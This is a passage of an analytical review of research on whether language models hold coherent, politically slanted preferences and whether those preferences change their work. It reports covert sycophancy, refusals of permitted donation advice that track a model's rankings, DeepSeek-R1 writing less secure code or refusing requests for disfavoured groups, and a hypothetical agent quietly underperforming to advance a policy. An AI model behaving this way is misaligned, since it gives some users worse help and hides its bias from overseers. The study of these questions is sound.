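Position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its letter or place in the list, affected these answers too. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer A whichever order they came in, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. A critic could take this as a sign that the choices have little to do with the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model expresses indifference by choosing the same letter in both orders when forced to pick. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Its position bias therefore appeared only near the amount at which it valued the two about equally. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and across many models it clearly improved predictions on held-out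 pairs.

The car example is good evidence that GPT-4o had a preference despite its habit of answering A. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the letter to signal neutrality, since a bias towards A that was too weak to outweigh a real difference would produce the same answers. The bias is much stronger in other models. Wang and colleagues, whose models had to carry out the tasks they chose, estimated it separately from the models' preferences. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two equally attractive job tasks by odds of 257 to 1. A bias of that size would override most real preferences, so a model with a moderate preference could produce a 50–50 average as easily as an indifferent one. Models that reasoned before answering had smaller biases on average.

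### Uncertain outcomes and internal traces

A ranking only puts outcomes in order. Economists often want more from a utility scale, namely that the utility of a gamble should equal the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

U(gamble) = Σ p_i U(o_i)

If a model gives one candidate's victory a utility of 2 and another's a utility of 1, and considers them equally likely to win, it should rate the news that one of the two has won at 1.5. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with gambles that had stated probabilities and with events whose probabilities the model had to estimate, such as a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028. They compared that event with victories by individual candidates. In both tests, the more capable models' utilities came closer to the probability-weighted average.

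They also trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict an outcome's utility from the internal activity that the outcome produced in each of three Llama models. In the smallest model the probe did little better than chance, and in the largest it came close to the accuracy of the fitted scale. The largest model's activity evidently contains information about how the model will rank an outcome. But a probe can find information that a model does not use, so this result does not show whether the same activity affects anything besides A-or-B answers.

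### Political rankings

The researchers wrote 150 American policy proposals on subjects such as healthcare, education and immigration. One would abolish the federal death penalty and encourage states to do the same. They fitted a scale for each model in the usual way. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer the questions as more than 30 political figures and typical party members. For example, one prompt began by telling it that it was Joe Biden.

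Mazeika and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of rankings differ most, to place models and politicians on one map. One left-to-right direction accounted for 74 per cent of the variation, and the next direction for 9 per cent. Most language models were close together on the map, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

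The 74 per cent describes how the rankings on the map differ from one another, not how firmly any one model holds its ranking. Some of that figure comes from including imitations of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, which were bound to differ along party lines. The politicians' positions come from Llama imitating them, so the map is better evidence that the models resemble one another than of how far each is from a real senator.

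The question presents each option as an observation about the world and asks the model which state of the world it prefers. News that the United States has introduced a carbon tax is also evidence about who controls Congress and how worried the public is about the climate. A model could therefore prefer that world without wanting the tax for its own sake, and its answer would not show whether it would choose the tax if it were making the decision.

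### Retraining a model on an assembly's choices

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace one model's ranking with that of a simulated citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected people who discuss a public question and then make recommendations. The researchers drew profiles from American census data, including age, occupation, income and state, and made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability. Llama 3.3 70B then answered each question as six of these citizens.

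The questions were 12,746 pairs drawn from 373 outcomes. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on four-fifths of them to give A and B the same probabilities as the citizens' votes, then tested it on the rest. Its agreement with the majority of the citizens rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and it moved away from the cluster of other models on the political map. The researchers describe this as a visible reduction in political bias and as evidence that the training generalised.

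The test questions probably paired outcomes the model had already seen in training. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model could have learned roughly how each one ranked and used that to answer the remaining pairs. The movement on the map is better evidence of generalisation, to the extent that the 150 policies were not among the 373 outcomes.

Whether the new ranking is less biased depends on the assembly. These citizens voted without discussing anything, although discussion is much of the reason for holding an assembly. The prompt also told the model not to assume "far left ideologies" for Democrats or "moderate ideologies" for Republicans. Those instructions may have been meant to correct how the model usually imitates party members, but as written they push both parties to the right. A different prompt would have produced a different target, and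 the same training would presumably have moved the model towards it.

The experiment shows that training on about 10,000 examples can rewrite the ranking a small model expresses. A developer might therefore be able to change an unwanted political ranking with little data, and someone else might be able to introduce one the same way.

### Forced choices and the value of a life

The most widely criticised findings in *Utility Engineering* concern what the researchers call exchange rates. They asked models to compare saving different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

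U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here N is the number of people from country X, and a and b are fitted numbers. Setting the curves for two countries equal gives the numbers of lives that the model treats as equivalent. The researchers reported that GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equivalent to one Japanese life.

Such ratios can make a modest lean look extreme, because when a model's answers depend only weakly on how many people are saved, a small difference between countries turns into a large ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both curves have a slope a of 0.2 and Japan's b is higher by 0.46. The number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is then e^(0.46/0.2), or about ten. But if the model compares equal numbers of people, and each outcome has a variance of 0.5, it picks the Japanese option only 68 per cent of the time.

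In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the forced choice had produced the difference. They gave GPT-4o every pairing of the 11 countries in the original analysis, in both orders, using two answer scales. The four-point scale required the model to lean one way, while the five-point scale included "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o again preferred some countries to others on the four-point scale, but it chose "no preference" every time on the five-point scale. Khan and colleagues conclude that answers like these are largely a product of how researchers ask for them.

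Mazeika and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to this experiment, but their paper suggests part of one. They note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, and argue that its overall pattern of choices reveals the preference it denies. On that view, answering "no preference" is another form of the denial. Developers train models to treat people equally, so a model could give the approved answer and still favor some people over others when it has to choose.

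Their defence of position bias is harder to reconcile with this. If a model without a preference ends up at 50–50 once the orders are averaged, then GPT-4o, which called itself indifferent on every pair, should have shown no hierarchy on the four-point scale, but it showed one. Either it was not really indifferent, or having to choose introduced considerations that don't apply when it can stay neutral. The experiment cannot distinguish between these. The difference matters because an agent might treat two groups alike when it can, but favour one when it has to decide whom to help first.

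Khan and colleagues used average ratings instead of exchange rates, so they repeated the general finding but not the ten-to-one figure. They also tested only one model, on a question that most people would say has only one decent answer. A model has less reason to call a carbon tax and an income tax cut equal, so it might choose the middle option less often when comparing them. When the Mahajan team let models decline to rank general values, the remaining choices better predicted the models' forced choices in dilemmas.

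Other experiments in *Randomness, Not Representation* suggest that the problem extends beyond forced choice. Five models judged pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Asking the models to rate each letter separately instead of comparing the two shifted the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating also shifted three, and so did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make such evaluations worthless, and accept that preferences may be stable in narrower settings. They recommend, among other things, that researchers publish their plans before running a test, so that nobody can pick the format that gives the most striking answer.

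### Choices that the model has to carry out

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten developers, and each model had to start on the task it picked. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, and a few were the researchers' own. In another, the models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a collection of work assignments in 44 occupations.

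The researchers scored the options with a Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Thurstone's, and expressed the scores in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. A gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds that a model picks the higher-scored option. More capable models had stronger preferences on both the Quora questions (r = 0.51) and the professional tasks (r = 0.55), and they had fewer cycles on the Quora questions (r = −0.67). These results support the earlier finding about scale, and they come from newer models, different material and choices that the models had to act on.

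The trend in cycles partly reflects position bias. A model that usually takes the first option will produce cycles when the order varies from pair to pair. Once Wang and colleagues removed the models with the strongest biases, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation, at −0.43, was no longer significant. For professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 and could easily have been chance. The researchers prefer the results for all 20 models because a cycle is inconsistent whatever causes it, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe behaviour. The smaller set is more informative about whether capable models have better-ordered preferences, because some of the improvement in the full set may come only from weaker position bias.

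The design also split the 200 questions into 20 groups of ten, with one question from each category, and compared questions only within a group. Few cycles within these groups would not guarantee a consistent order across all 200. Wang and colleagues also cite a study from about the same time by Yamin and co-authors, which found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

The models had fairly similar preferences. They favoured explaining concepts and solving technical problems, and all 20 tended to avoid ethical judgements and requests for recommendations. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. These scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar questions in the baseline group, so a model would choose one over a baseline question about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids giving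 unwelcome answers by choosing other questions.

The evidence for that interpretation is incomplete. Each model labelled the questions itself, and the labels differed moderately between models. An unwelcome truth may also have other features that lead a model to avoid it, such as a risk of causing harm.

These are preferences over tasks, and none of the experiments covered political outcomes. A model that avoids a question about whether a carbon tax is fair may have no view on the tax, or a strong one. The result does suggest a problem for political tests, because many political questions call for an ethical judgement or an answer that some users will not like. A model that declines such a question, or answers that both sides have a point, may dislike the task rather than be neutral about the policy. Whether models also put less effort into tasks they dislike, or give worse advice on them,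 is a separate question.

### What the ranking could be a ranking of

In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that their results suggested "genuine internal utilities". They dropped "genuine" from the conference version but still held that models have meaningful values in the sense used in decision theory. In that sense, which is close to revealed preference theory, the claim is modest, and there is good evidence that many choices fit one ordering. They make a stronger claim when they suggest that models are acquiring goals of their own.

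A scale that fits a system's choices well doesn't establish that the system has preferences it would act on. A program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet would have no cycles in its choices, and a fitted scale would predict nearly all of them. Any system that assigns each option a number and picks the option with the higher one will look perfectly coherent, whatever the number measures. For a language model, the number could be how favourably its training text describes a policy, how often that text links the policy to people it describes favourably, or how much raters liked answers that supported the policy.

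This explanation fits several of the findings. The rankings of capable models resemble one another, and Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect this is because the models share so much training text. A model that had learned which policies go with which party would rank them along a left-to-right line even if it had no political goals. The result of the gamble about the 2028 election does not require a goal either. If a model has learned an attitude to each likely Democratic candidate, its attitude to "a Democrat wins" could be a blend of those.

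When Llama 3.3 70B answered as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for its rankings as Sanders and as Trump. The same model thus produced recognisably different political rankings on request, and nobody would say that it had both Sanders's goals and Trump's. The ranking it gives without an assigned character may belong more firmly to the assistant persona, but the ranking's coherence alone does not show that.

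One result from Mazeika and colleagues seems to support the view that models have goals. In 20 short scenarios, such as working hard and then winning or missing a promotion, larger models valued the earlier step roughly in proportion to how likely it was to lead to the better ending. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, with hard work making promotion less likely, so the rankings do reflect which steps usually lead to which outcomes. But people write favourably about both hard work and promotion, and a model could learn to favour both without valuing one as a means to the other. In answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. This extends the ranking from choices between lettered options to written answers, but learned associations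 could also produce that result.

A model that has only learned to associate carbon taxes with good government might still recommend them more often, so the association is not necessarily harmless. Many human political preferences probably began the same way. The difference between an association and a goal matters most when a policy stops serving its purpose. A researcher could ask a model to choose between a carbon tax that raises global emissions by driving factories abroad and a road-building programme that lowers them. If the model still chose the tax, it would be responding to the policy's name. If it switched to the road programme, it would be responding to emissions, but it would only have said which outcome was better, without doing anything to bring it about.

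## Does the preference change what the model does

If a model ranks a carbon tax highly, that ranking might also affect work in which nobody asks for its opinion, such as checking a spreadsheet for a group that campaigns for the tax. Two experiments published in 2026 looked for such effects. In one, models recommended donations in line with their rankings. Neither experiment found much sign that models do better work for the causes they rank highly, or could rule out a small effect.

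### What a fair test needs

A researcher should measure a model's preference in one conversation and its behaviour in another. Otherwise, a model that has just declared its support for a carbon tax might write a better leaflet for the tax's supporters only because that is consistent with its earlier statement. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured the two separately because most earlier studies had not.

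The task should also stay the same while the beneficiary changes. If a model writes a better speech for a carbon tax than against one, the reason may be that its training text contained better examples of speeches for it. If a researcher asks for the same translation twice and changes only the cause that will receive the prize money, a difference in quality is stronger evidence of a preference.

The researcher needs a control which shows that the behaviour can change at all. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave models programming problems from the LiveCodeBench test. The models solved 57.7 per cent when success would fund an outcome they ranked highly, 59.5 per cent when it would fund one they ranked low, and 57.3 per cent when nothing was at stake. But urging models to do their best had not raised their scores on this test either. They were probably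 already doing as well as they could, so we can learn little about their preferences from this result.

### Advice and refusals

Slama and her co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied five unnamed models from two developers. Their experiment used 72 entities, all of one kind, which they described only as something a person could donate to. Because it used only one kind of entity, the experiment did not test whether the results carry over to political parties or candidates.

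To measure preferences, the researchers asked each model which of two entities had "the most positive impact on the world". They went through all 2,556 pairs five times, alternating which entity came first, and turned the answers into Elo scores. They also had each model rank 36 of the entities in a single list, which agreed closely with the Elo ranking (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). When asked for alphabetical order instead, the models sorted the names almost perfectly, and that order was unrelated to the impact ranking, so they were not just producing the same list regardless of the question.

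In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. The models' recommendations correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with their preference scores. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

The models often declined to recommend anything, so in the main experiments the researchers supplied the opening words of a compliant answer or told the model to begin with them. To study the refusals, they stopped doing this and repeated each question until the model chose, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

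The reasons the models gave for refusing also varied with their rankings. The three models from the second developer called the donation a personal decision in 51 to 61 per cent of refusals for the quarter of entities they ranked lowest, and in 96 to 99 per cent for the quarter they ranked highest. They appealed to neutrality in 27 to 30 per cent of refusals for the lowest quarter and in 1 or 2 per cent for the highest. A user who received one such refusal could not tell that it was related to the model's ranking.

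But the ranking may not have caused the refusals. Entities that a model ranks low are probably more controversial on average, and developers train models to be careful with controversial subjects. Comparing equally controversial entities would help separate caution from dislike.

### Slanted advice and effort for a cause

The donation question nearly repeats the preference question. A model that has named one entity as doing more good in the world has little reason to recommend donating to the other, whether or not it has a preference about where the money goes. The request to divide $100,000 even included an instruction to give more to "more useful" entities. An adviser giving an honest assessment, or a system that had learned which names usually appear beside praise, would produce the same correlations between the answers to the two questions.

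Suppose a user asks a model to translate a recipe into English and mentions that the fee will go to a campaign for a carbon tax. The tax has no bearing on how the recipe should read. If the model translates it better than it would for a campaign against the tax, its preference between the campaigns is guiding its behaviour, because it has affected work that does not call for an opinion. The donation advice does not show such a preference, because the user asked for the model's judgement.

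Slanted advice can still matter in politics, since many people could receive it even if the model works equally hard for everyone. But it is easier to detect than unequal effort, because a researcher can ask matched questions about two parties and compare the answers. Unequal effort would be hidden in the quality of ordinary work, and each customer would see only their own version. Unequal effort is also closer to what a model would need to help a candidate on its own initiative, because most campaign work is jobs such as cleaning up mailing lists and drafting schedules, where nobody asks the assistant whom it supports.

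### Reading questions and longer tasks

Slama and her co-authors tested effort with BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The simulated user was in a competition and promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a named entity if the model got the answer right. The table gives rank correlations between each model's preferences and its behaviour. A positive correlation means the model gave better treatment to the entities it preferred, by recommending them more, refusing less often or answering more accurately.

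| Model | Donation advice | Refusals to advise | Accuracy, 9,427 questions | Accuracy, 3,270 other questions | Refusals on reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.21 | Never refused |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.38 | Never refused |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.29 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Models B and C were more accurate for entities they preferred, and both results held on the second set of questions. Model D was less accurate for entities it preferred, and it also refused more often when a preferred entity would benefit. Slama and colleagues had decided in advance that a positive result in two of the five models would count as weak evidence of a general effect.

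The correlation of 0.64 for Model C makes the effect look larger than it is. The model's accuracy ranged from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. Each entity's score came from thousands of questions, so even a tiny difference in accuracy could affect the ranking. A user who asked Model C a hundred questions would on average get less than one extra right answer by naming one of the most preferred entities instead of one of the least preferred.

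The next experiments used agents, which could search the web and run programs. The agents attempted 53 tasks from GAIA, a test of simple research and problem-solving, and 16 from Cybench, a set of computer security puzzles. Success would bring donations to one of the five entities the model liked most or one of the five it liked least. No model did significantly better for its favourites on either test.

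Those tests were too small to find an effect like Model C's. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two success rates near p, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

attempts on each side. With p at 0.89 and d at 0.006, that is 7.84 × 0.1958 / 0.000036, or roughly 43,000. The GAIA comparison had 53 tasks, five entities and five repetitions on each side, which makes 1,325 attempts. If there had been a real advantage of 0.6 points, a comparison of that size would have found it about 8 per cent of the time, hardly more often than it would report a difference that did not exist.

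| Test | Attempts on each side | Smallest reliably detectable difference, success rate near 89% | The same, success rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 1,325 | 3.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Cybench | 400 | 6.2 points | 9.9 points |

By contrast, a single pass through the larger set of reading questions with five entities produces 47,135 answers. The agent results therefore rule out only a large effect, one that would make an agent fail several more tasks per hundred when working for a cause it disliked.

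The formula treats every attempt as independent, which is a simplification. Comparing the same task under both conditions removes some of the noise, so a paired analysis could use fewer attempts. But 25 attempts at each of 53 tasks reveal less about agents' work in general than attempts at 1,325 different tasks would. The experiment also had no condition in which someone urged the agents to try harder, so it is unclear how much their scores could have changed.

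Slama and her co-authors offer two explanations for the weak effects. Training models to be helpful may suppress a preference, which could return when a task is ambiguous or the training is weaker. Or the preferences may be learned associations, which are enough to put names in a consistent order but have little influence on anything else. The researchers think associations more likely explain what they observed. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so they measured something like an immediate reaction. An agent that thought at length about who would benefit might behave differently.

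### Work done for a prize

Zhou and Ackerman chose tasks that a model could do visibly better or worse. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, translated passages from Chinese and wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, and reports on technical failures. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

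The outcomes came from each model's own ranking, which the researchers fitted with the Thurstonian method. Three of the four groups of outcomes involved saving the lives of people of a given religion, people from a given country, or animals of a given species. The fourth consisted of 136 American policy proposals. The fitted scales correctly predicted 92.1 per cent of the policy choices that the researchers had held back, so the policy rankings were coherent by the usual standard. Five of the seven models ranked a nationwide ban on abortion last, and five ranked a larger tax credit for families with children in their top three. One model, MiMo V2.5 Pro, ranked a national cap-and-trade system, which is similar to a carbon tax, in its top three.

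For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its ranking as the prize and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without seeing the prize, comparing each pair in both orders. There were 75 comparisons for every combination of model, task and group of outcomes, or 8,400 in all. More than half ended in ties, which left 3,865 for calculating the win rates.

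| Difference between the two prompts | Version counted | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high or ranked low | High | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Outcome ranked high or a children's hospital project | High | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| With or without a plea for maximum effort | With | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

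A favoured outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the work, while a plea for effort improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea made essays 17 words longer on average and failure reports 66 words longer, and it improved features such as depth of argument. A favoured outcome changed the average length of essays, grant summaries and failure reports by fewer than five words. It still had no detectable effect on essays when the models could reason before writing them.

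This is better evidence against a general link between ranking and effort than the agent tests were, because the controls show that the writing could change and that the judging could detect it. The interval still includes win rates up to 53.6 per cent. The test was less sensitive for political policies alone. If the ties fell evenly across the four groups, about 966 policy comparisons counted, which is enough to reliably detect only a win rate of about 54.5 per cent or more.

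### The exception among political policies

If rankings affect effort, the effect should grow with the distance between the two outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman sorted their comparisons into ten groups by that distance. The win rates ranged from 46.9 to 57.3 per cent without a clear trend, but the highest was in the group with the largest distances, where an effect would be easiest to see.

The researchers said this result came entirely from the policy domain. The models' essays were no better when a prize would fund a policy they favoured than when the prompt stated no outcome, so the result may reflect slightly worse essays when the prize would fund a policy they strongly disfavoured.

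The finding could be chance. The group contained about 387 comparisons, and if preferences made no difference, a result at least that far from 50 per cent would occur about once in 240 tries. Across ten groups, the chance of at least one such result is about one in 25. The researchers also attributed the result to politics only after seeing the data. A new experiment using only policies from the two ends of each model's ranking could settle the question fairly cheaply.

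The results for harmful causes, such as research into weapons designed to harm particular ethnic groups, make an effect on behaviour more plausible, though. Even after the researchers removed refusals, essays for these causes were 15 words shorter than essays for no cause, and grant summaries were 20 words shorter. The researchers chose the causes rather than taking them from the models' rankings, but any of the models would presumably have ranked them near the bottom. An outcome that a model strongly disfavours can therefore sometimes reduce the quality of its work, so Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that the measured preferences have no effect on behaviour is a little too broad.

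That reduction could come from training to refuse dangerous requests rather than from a wish to prevent the outcome. A milder form of the same trained response could produce a short, weak essay. Perhaps requests to argue for mass deportation or a ban on abortion trigger it in some models. A campaign for such a policy would still get slightly worse drafts, but the trained aversion would not lead the model to look for other ways to stop the policy.

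### Objections to the missing effect

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, since few real competitions would fund a change in tax law as the prize for an essay on an unrelated subject. The researchers answer that harmful causes did change the models' work when they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models seldom expressed suspicion when they reasoned in writing. The second point is stronger, because a model trained to avoid dangerous subjects might respond to the mere mention of a weapon, whether or not it thought the prize was real. Researchers who can inspect a network's internal activity could look for disbelief that the written reasoning leaves out.

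Entries for favoured outcomes were no better than entries for the children's hospital project, while a simple plea for effort produced clearly better entries than that project did. The models therefore had room to improve, so the lack of effect probably isn't because they were already producing their best work. Their training may still tie quality so closely to instructions that no prize could affect it. If so, the training would explain why their preferences have no effect, as Slama and her co-authors also suggest.

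Zhou and Ackerman concede that they could not afford to test the most capable models, which have more coherent rankings that might influence their work more. The experiment also lacked a human comparison. A professional translator might do equally careful work for a charity she admires and one she dislikes, and few people would conclude that she had no preference between them. The lack of an effect on effort is therefore stronger evidence about how a model will do its job than about whether it has preferences.

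### Liking a task and wanting an outcome

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 small tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks and carried out the tasks one at a time. When a model chose the same task from a pair twice, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other. The ratings also correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with the overall quality of the work, as judged by another model.

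Here the tasks differed and nothing depended on the outcome. The models gave low ratings to counting from one to a billion, which a language model cannot do well, and high ratings to explaining code, which models are good at. A model could produce the correlation by predicting which tasks it would perform well, without putting more effort into the ones it liked. The ratings also resembled human attitudes. They correlated at 0.47 with people's guesses about how motivated a typical person would be, and the models rated themselves as highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter.

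In part of the experiment, Nahum and colleagues kept the task fixed and added a sentence before it, such as one promising $1,000 for success or one calling the work meaningless. Discouraging sentences lowered effort and quality in every model, while encouraging ones had mixed effects. One of the discouraging sentences included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less. These results agree with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that the wording of a prompt can change how well a model works. Neither experiment found that a model's own ranking of outcomes changes how well it works.

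The distinction matters for elections because a model might rate speechwriting highly and write excellent speeches for every party. A campaign manager might think the model was enthusiastic about the candidate when it was only well suited to the job.

### When political work is worse for another reason

A model can produce worse work for one party than for another without making less effort. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* compared ten models' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, on party documents in 37 languages. Texts from far-right and nationalist parties were less predictable to the models than those from social democratic parties, and perplexity was related to how well the models translated such texts. The pattern was much the same in base models and the assistants built from them, so it probably came from the first stage of training.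 A nationalist party could therefore get a worse translation of its manifesto because the model had learned less about that kind of language.

Models can also respond differently to matching requests about opposing political subjects. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It wrote a long list of harms for Christianity, but declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered more guarded criticism of particular doctrines and movements. On a public set of paired requests from Anthropic, they found that GPT-5.5 treated the two sides comparably in 90 per cent of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91 per cent and Grok 4.3 in 53 per cent.

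A gap of this kind is output slant, and it can disadvantage one side. But the two tasks in a pair differ. A model may be more cautious about Islam because its developers worried about hatred of a religious minority, and that caution would not show that the model works less hard for anyone.

The same research offers some evidence that slant and ranking are connected. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts to treat opposing sides alike. Its score on Anthropic's paired requests rose from 82 to 98 per cent. In forced choices, it also came closer to valuing the lives of different racial groups equally and chose more centrist policies, although the training had not used either kind of question. The training might have changed an underlying preference, or taught a general habit of balance that affected both the writing and the choices. Changing only the ranking,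 and then measuring whether unrelated work changed, would be a more direct test.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the computer security company CrowdStrike, gives the clearest sign that a customer's political associations can affect a model's ordinary work. CrowdStrike gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 the same 50 programming tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer. With no description, 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 per cent did. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some of these cases it planned the whole program in its private reasoning and then refused to write it.

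The figure for Tibet is less certain than it looks. Each description received 250 answers, so if the baseline also had 250, the 8.2-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. With 121 descriptions, about six would differ significantly from the baseline by chance. The comparison also changed both the type of customer and the place, so an industrial control system somewhere else would have been a better baseline. But CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for several subjects that are sensitive in China, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which is harder to attribute to chance.

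CrowdStrike did not measure how DeepSeek-R1 ranked these groups, so the experiment cannot link the flaws to a preference. The company thinks it unlikely that the developer trained the model to write insecure code for them. It suggests that training meant to satisfy Chinese law taught the model to associate the groups' names with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Whatever the cause, customers from such a group would receive worse software.

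A test with political parties could combine the strengths of these experiments. Researchers would first record how a model ranks the parties. Then, in new conversations, they would ask it to repair the same donation page or summarise the same budget for each party, changing only the party's name. They would also ask for maximum effort in one version, to check that the work could improve. If they judged the results in pairs, they would need about 4,900 untied comparisons to detect a win rate of 52 per cent for the preferred party, which is more than Zhou and Ackerman had across all four of their groups of outcomes.

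## Is the model pursuing a political outcome

A model could write slightly better essays for a cause it ranks highly without trying to make the cause succeed. The experiments on effort found little sign of unequal work. They also couldn't test whether a model had a goal or just a habit. The two lead to different behaviour when a model's first attempt to help a cause is blocked or when the help is counterproductive, and the experiments included neither situation.

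### What a goal predicts

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) takes the contrast between habits and goal-directed behaviour from psychology. A habit depends little on whether its result is still worth having, while goal-directed behaviour depends on what the action will achieve. Someone who drives towards the office on a day off is following a habit, whereas taking a side street when roadworks close the main road is goal-directed.

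If an agent in a legislator's office wants a carbon tax to pass, we should expect it to promote the tax before the vote and stop afterwards, because nothing it writes can then change the result. If an editor deletes its favourable paragraph, it should look for another way to help, such as choosing different sources. It should sometimes do its assigned task less well to help the tax pass, perhaps by leaving out an estimate the legislator asked for. In a new session, with no memory of its earlier work, it should favour the tax again, even if by different means.

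Each of these signs is weak alone. Documents about laws that have already passed tend to argue less, so a model that imitates them would also stop promoting the tax after the vote. An agent may restore a deleted paragraph because it takes the deletion for a technical fault. An agent with a weak preference might never give up anything for it, so its failure to do so would not show that it has no goal. Several signs that all point to the same outcome would be much harder to explain unless the model were pursuing that outcome.

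### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. For a single decision, their measure is

G = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(d | s) − ln(1/k)]

p_β(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

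In this formula, s is the situation, d is the action the system takes, and k is the number of actions available. U is how good an action would be if the system had the goal in question, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. β describes how reliably the system pursues the goal, and the researcher picks the value that best predicts the system's behaviour. G is the improvement in prediction from assuming the goal instead of guessing at random.

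In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that action a probability of 80 per cent. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always went left would be fully predictable but would score 0, because it would find the cheese only half the time. An agent that helped one candidate in 60 per cent of decisions and the opponent in the rest would score only 0.02.

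The score is always 0 for an outcome the system cannot affect. If no voter will read a page, an agent editing it cannot count as pursuing an election result through those edits, whatever they say. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, so a researcher has to check separately whether the system is seeking the outcome or avoiding it.

To calculate G, a researcher needs a list of possible actions and either a suspected goal or a set of outcomes that might matter to the system. The researcher must also be able to try different behaviours in the same environment and observe the results, so a log of past conversations is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulated world of 40 squares, and they warn that the calculation may be impractical in larger settings.

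Whether a model appears to pursue an outcome can depend on which outcome researchers measure. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring whether a language model pursues the text it writes would be uninformative. A political test has to measure something outside the text, such as votes.

Even that may not be enough, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it will score at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. If an agent can influence an election only through the wording of a page, its score for the election will therefore never be higher than its score for the wording. Telling output slant from a political goal requires a situation in which slanted wording would not advance that goal, such as when the page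 goes online after the polls have closed.

### Effort towards an assigned goal

Everitt and colleagues asked how much of its ability a model uses on a goal that somebody gives it. Their formula is

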